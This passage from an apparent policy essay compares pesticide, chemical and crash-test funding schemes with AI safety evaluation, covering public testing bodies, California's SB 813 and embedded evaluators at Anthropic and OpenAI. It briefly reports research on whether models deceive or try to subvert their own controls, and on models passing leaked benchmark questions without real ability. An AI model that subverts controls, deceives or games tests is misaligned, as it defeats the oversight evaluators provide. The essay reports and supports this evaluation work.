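The IR-4 Project, which the US Department of Agriculture runs with state universities, has carried out pesticide residue studies at public expense since 1963. Growers and researchers propose a pesticide and a crop, and participants at a yearly workshop decide which requests come first. The pesticide's maker must agree to add the crop to its label. IR-4 then runs the field trials, has the residues measured and submits the data to the EPA.

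The department's main grant was about $15 million a year in the early 2020s. IR-4 has helped secure more than 20,000 approved uses, and economists at Michigan State University have estimated that it contributes about $9 billion a year to the American economy. Farmers would have produced some of that anyway with other pesticides or crops, but the true gain would exceed the grant even if it were only a hundredth of the estimate.

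The EPA makes this money go further by accepting studies of a few representative crops for a whole group. Residue trials on apples and pears, for example, also cover quinces and loquats. Brundage and colleagues note the beginnings of a similar rule for AI in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which contains criteria for deciding when one model is "similarly safe" to another. Grouping models is harder than grouping fruit, because resemblances between models are harder to see and a model can gain new abilities after it is tested.

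### Chemicals: pay a share or stay off the market

The EU makes chemical companies pay for their own tests but requires less testing from those that make or import small quantities. Under the REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company must register any chemical that it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. The required studies become more demanding at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

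Companies that register the same chemical in the EU normally have to do so jointly. They may not repeat a study on vertebrate animals that one of them already owns, and they must divide the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. Each company pays only towards the studies that its own tonnage requires. If the owner of a recent study and a newcomer can't agree on a price, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer rely on the study, so the owner can't use it to keep the newcomer out. The owner can then claim a share of the study's cost.

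By the last main deadline, in 2018, about 13,600 companies had submitted some 88,000 registrations for 21,500 chemicals, an average of roughly four per chemical. Many chemicals had only one registrant, who had nobody to share testing costs with. Requiring companies to share the cost of a study does not ensure its quality, and the agency could check only a fraction of the files. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they checked on the highest-volume chemicals lacked required data.

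A chemical's tonnage roughly indicates how many people it will reach, but is a poor guide to how poisonous it is. REACH partly corrects for this by applying separate controls to the most hazardous chemicals at any tonnage. A similar scale for AI, based on the number of users, would need the same exception for products that could let a single user cause a disaster.

### Crash tests paid for by governments and insurers

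Crash-test programmes publish their results. The US government has run one since the late 1970s, in addition to the minimum legal standards that carmakers certify their own cars against. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has run another since 1995 with money from car insurers, who have a direct interest in accurate results because they pay for injuries. Euro NCAP, the main European programme, has several governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups among its members, and carmakers pay for many of its tests.

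The insurers' institute found that drivers of cars it rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars it rated poor. Part of the difference may be that cautious people choose safer cars, but carmakers clearly respond to the tests. In 2012 the institute added a test that crashes the front corner of the car's driver's side into a barrier. Only three of the first eleven luxury cars tested did acceptably well, and manufacturers soon redesigned their cars.

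Some automakers had strengthened only the driver's side, the side that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested. In 2016, the institute crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then added a passenger-side rating.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who can use the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
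| IR-4 | Mostly taxpayers | The pesticide's maker, and growers of every crop in the group | More requests than money |
| REACH | Companies that sell the chemical | Those that paid a share | Poor data in many files |
| Crash tests | Governments, insurers, motoring groups and some carmakers | Everyone | Carmakers design for the test |

Of these schemes, only IR-4 is designed to help small markets. Crash-test programmes concentrate on popular models, so a rare sports car usually has no rating. A public AI testing body with a limited budget would have good reason to favour widely used products too, and the rope-tool firm would still be unable to afford the testing it needs.

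### Public bodies that test AI

Three public bodies do much of this work for AI, with very different resources and powers.

| Body | Resources | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Set up with no power to demand access to models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Much smaller; Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | Tests companies' unreleased models by voluntary agreement |
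| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, many of whom do other work | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines |

The British figures are AISI's own, as Brundage and colleagues reported them in January 2026. They are close to what the charity METR raised in commitments over six months this year. AISI publishes more about its methods than most governments do, and it gives away Inspect, software for building and running evaluations. Inspect spares developers the expense of writing their own software to run a model, record its answers and score them, but they still have to find realistic cases and pay experts to judge the results.

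CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testing such models is one of the more useful things a public body can do, because the developer of a free model may have no revenue to pay for testing.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has also bought technical help on AI safety through a tender worth about €9 million. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe also appointed 60 independent experts in June. Developers who sign the code of practice are expected to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, if they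 can find any. That condition could become a large loophole, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide assess frontier AI full-time from outside the companies.

Governments also share some of the testing. In July 2025, nine of them, counting the European Commission as one, announced a joint exercise in testing AI agents. Joint testing saves the most when it covers dangers that are the same everywhere, such as help with biological weapons, and less when it covers how a model handles a particular language or country's laws.

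### California's verification law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law creates a category of approved AI auditor, the "independent verification organization", and gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria and application procedure. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

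Under the statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Those that want an assessment can pay for one "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Because the state will cover the cost of approving auditors but not the audits themselves, which developers must pay for, the law doesn't help a firm that can't afford to be tested. However, the agency must, where practicable, accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, which could spare some developers a second audit.

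CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the bill under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to buy one, but there is a good case for the change, because Rogers found that some medical devices became safer after their makers lost a similar defence. Lawmakers also dropped a plan to charge auditors fees, which would probably have raised the price of an audit.

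A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add a Californian standard while national and international ones were still developing. This worry is reasonable for small firms because they save the most when one study satisfies every regulator.

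*SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Anthropic's June proposal for a stricter law, which would require developers of advanced AI to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see an unredacted copy of the developer's risk report and publish a review of it.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Without waiting for such a law, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, both with less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent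 evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all of its safety evidence because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

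| Evaluator | Host | Time | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | No end date announced | Assessing risk, with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

METR and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, are also part of the OpenAI pilot.

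OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. The pilot's six weeks are enough time to review a set of tests, but not to learn how a company behaves when a safety problem threatens a release date.

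The terms are still much better than they were in the summer. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that under the new arrangement, Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. METR has a similar right at Anthropic, and used it in November to list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can tell from that list how much of the conclusion depends on evidence they can't check.

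Embedding evaluators in companies doesn't make testing cheap, because each company has its own models, monitors and procedures. An evaluator that works at several companies can at least reuse its methods, as METR did in its pilot covering four companies.

### Publishing results that others can reuse

Evaluators also waste money by repeating each other's tests. According to Hugging Face, a developer may pay for a set of benchmark runs, an academic group for a partial repeat, an auditor for tests of the model versions it cares about, and a journalist for a spot check. If all four ran all of PaperBench at $9,500 each, they would spend $38,000, including $28,500 on repeats.

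Teams repeat tests because most evaluators publish only a final score. A score of 40% doesn't show which tasks the model failed, what tools it had or how many attempts it made. The EvalEval Coalition has designed Every Eval Ever, a common format for this information. Its software checks new entries and converts existing logs from popular evaluation tools, including Inspect. Dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection. With access to full records, the next team can spend its budget on testing new situations instead of repeating old tests.

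The coalition expects that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. That looks too optimistic for agent benchmarks, where the best shortening method already saves at least as much as using a result twice. But reuse keeps all the evidence, and it also works for tests that involve training a model.

Repeating some tests is worth paying for, because a developer's own results are more believable after an outsider has reproduced a random sample of them. The sample can be small.

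### Can evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

An evaluator that depends on a company may hesitate to criticise it. OpenAI supplied the computing credits for METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents. Critics have objected to this kind of dependence, including the writer SE Gyges in September 2026. Stan adds that the investigators ran their analysis on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, so they depended on OpenAI's technology as well as its credits.

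Free credits are arguably a weak bribe, because the evaluator uses them up in the investigation. If it had refused them, it would have had to spend $400,000 of donors' money on computing from the company it was investigating. The need to stay on good terms with the company is a more serious problem, because evaluators would depend on it for access even if a charity or government paid all their costs. Only a legal right of access, like the EU AI Office's, removes that need.

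When the audited company does pay, the arrangement can still be much better than usual. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the method of payment. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but it lets a developer choose its auditor, and therefore drop one it finds too strict.

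### Shared errors and leaked questions

When many products rely on one test, a single mistake can affect them all. Suppose ten case C products share a component and the cheap test from the section on partial assurance, which misses one unsafe product in five. There is a 1% chance that the component is unsafe and the test misses it. All ten products would then go on sale unsafe and could do $2 billion of harm. If the products were unrelated and each had its own test, the average harm would be the same, but unsafe products would usually go on sale one at a time, and society would have a chance to learn from the first accident.

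The developers could spend some of their savings on a second test of a different kind. Two cheap tests would cost each of ten developers $0.1 million. If the tests missed faults independently, together they would catch 96% of unsafe components and reduce the chance of a shared disaster from 1% to 0.2%. That would make even case B worth selling, at a gain of about $1.4 million a product. But two tests, like independently written programs, may well fail on the same difficult cases.

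Public tests also lose their value once the questions reach the models' training data. A model that has seen the answers can pass without the ability or restraint the test was meant to measure. Evaluators can prevent this by reserving some questions, but a review cited by Hugging Face found that seven of 17 agent benchmarks had no reserved questions. Sharing full records makes leaks more likely, because the records contain the tasks.

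Anyone can have the software, the scores and a sample of the questions, while a trusted body keeps the rest private and tests new products on them. The shared rope collection would work the same way, with some ropes that no developer ever saw. A shared test also has running costs, because somebody has to pay for the trusted body and for new questions as the old ones become less useful.

### Who should pay

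Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for tests of products made by some of the world's richest companies. A large developer can afford to test its main model, so a public body that pays for the test is mostly saving the company money. The objection is weaker when the state tests to protect itself, for example from cyberattacks, and it doesn't apply to small developers who would otherwise not test. A subsidy can also exclude the products that need it least, though the orphan-drug incentives largely fail to do so.

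| Source of money | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on an industry | Large firms pay most, and none can opt out | Needs a law; free products contribute nothing |
| Fee for each test | Whoever wants the product approved pays | Keeps small firms out unless the state waives it |
| General taxation | Can pay for products with few users, and for free models | Competes with everything else in the budget |
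| Philanthropy | Quick, and free to try new methods | Carries no right of access, and donors can stop |

A levy seems to suit frontier AI best. A charge of 0.1% on revenue would raise $40 million a year from a company with sales of $40 billion, and $150 from a firm with sales of $150,000. Brundage and colleagues also think even a small levy could pay for many more audits, but they do not recommend one because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. They see promise in having insurers pay as well, as with crash tests, but that depends on insurers being willing to cover the harm.

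Fees work well when applicants are large. They pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs and let the agency hire enough reviewers to decide quickly, but they also make it depend on the industry it regulates. Philanthropy has funded most of the independent evaluation that exists today, including METR's, and it remains the easiest way to pay for untried methods.

The people exposed to the danger are often the best ones to pay for testing a specialist product. Neither the rope-tool firm nor its 300 subscribers could raise $3 million. But American ski areas receive about 60 million visits a year, so a charge of five cents a visit for one season would pay for a $3 million collection of ropes that every developer of such a tool could use.
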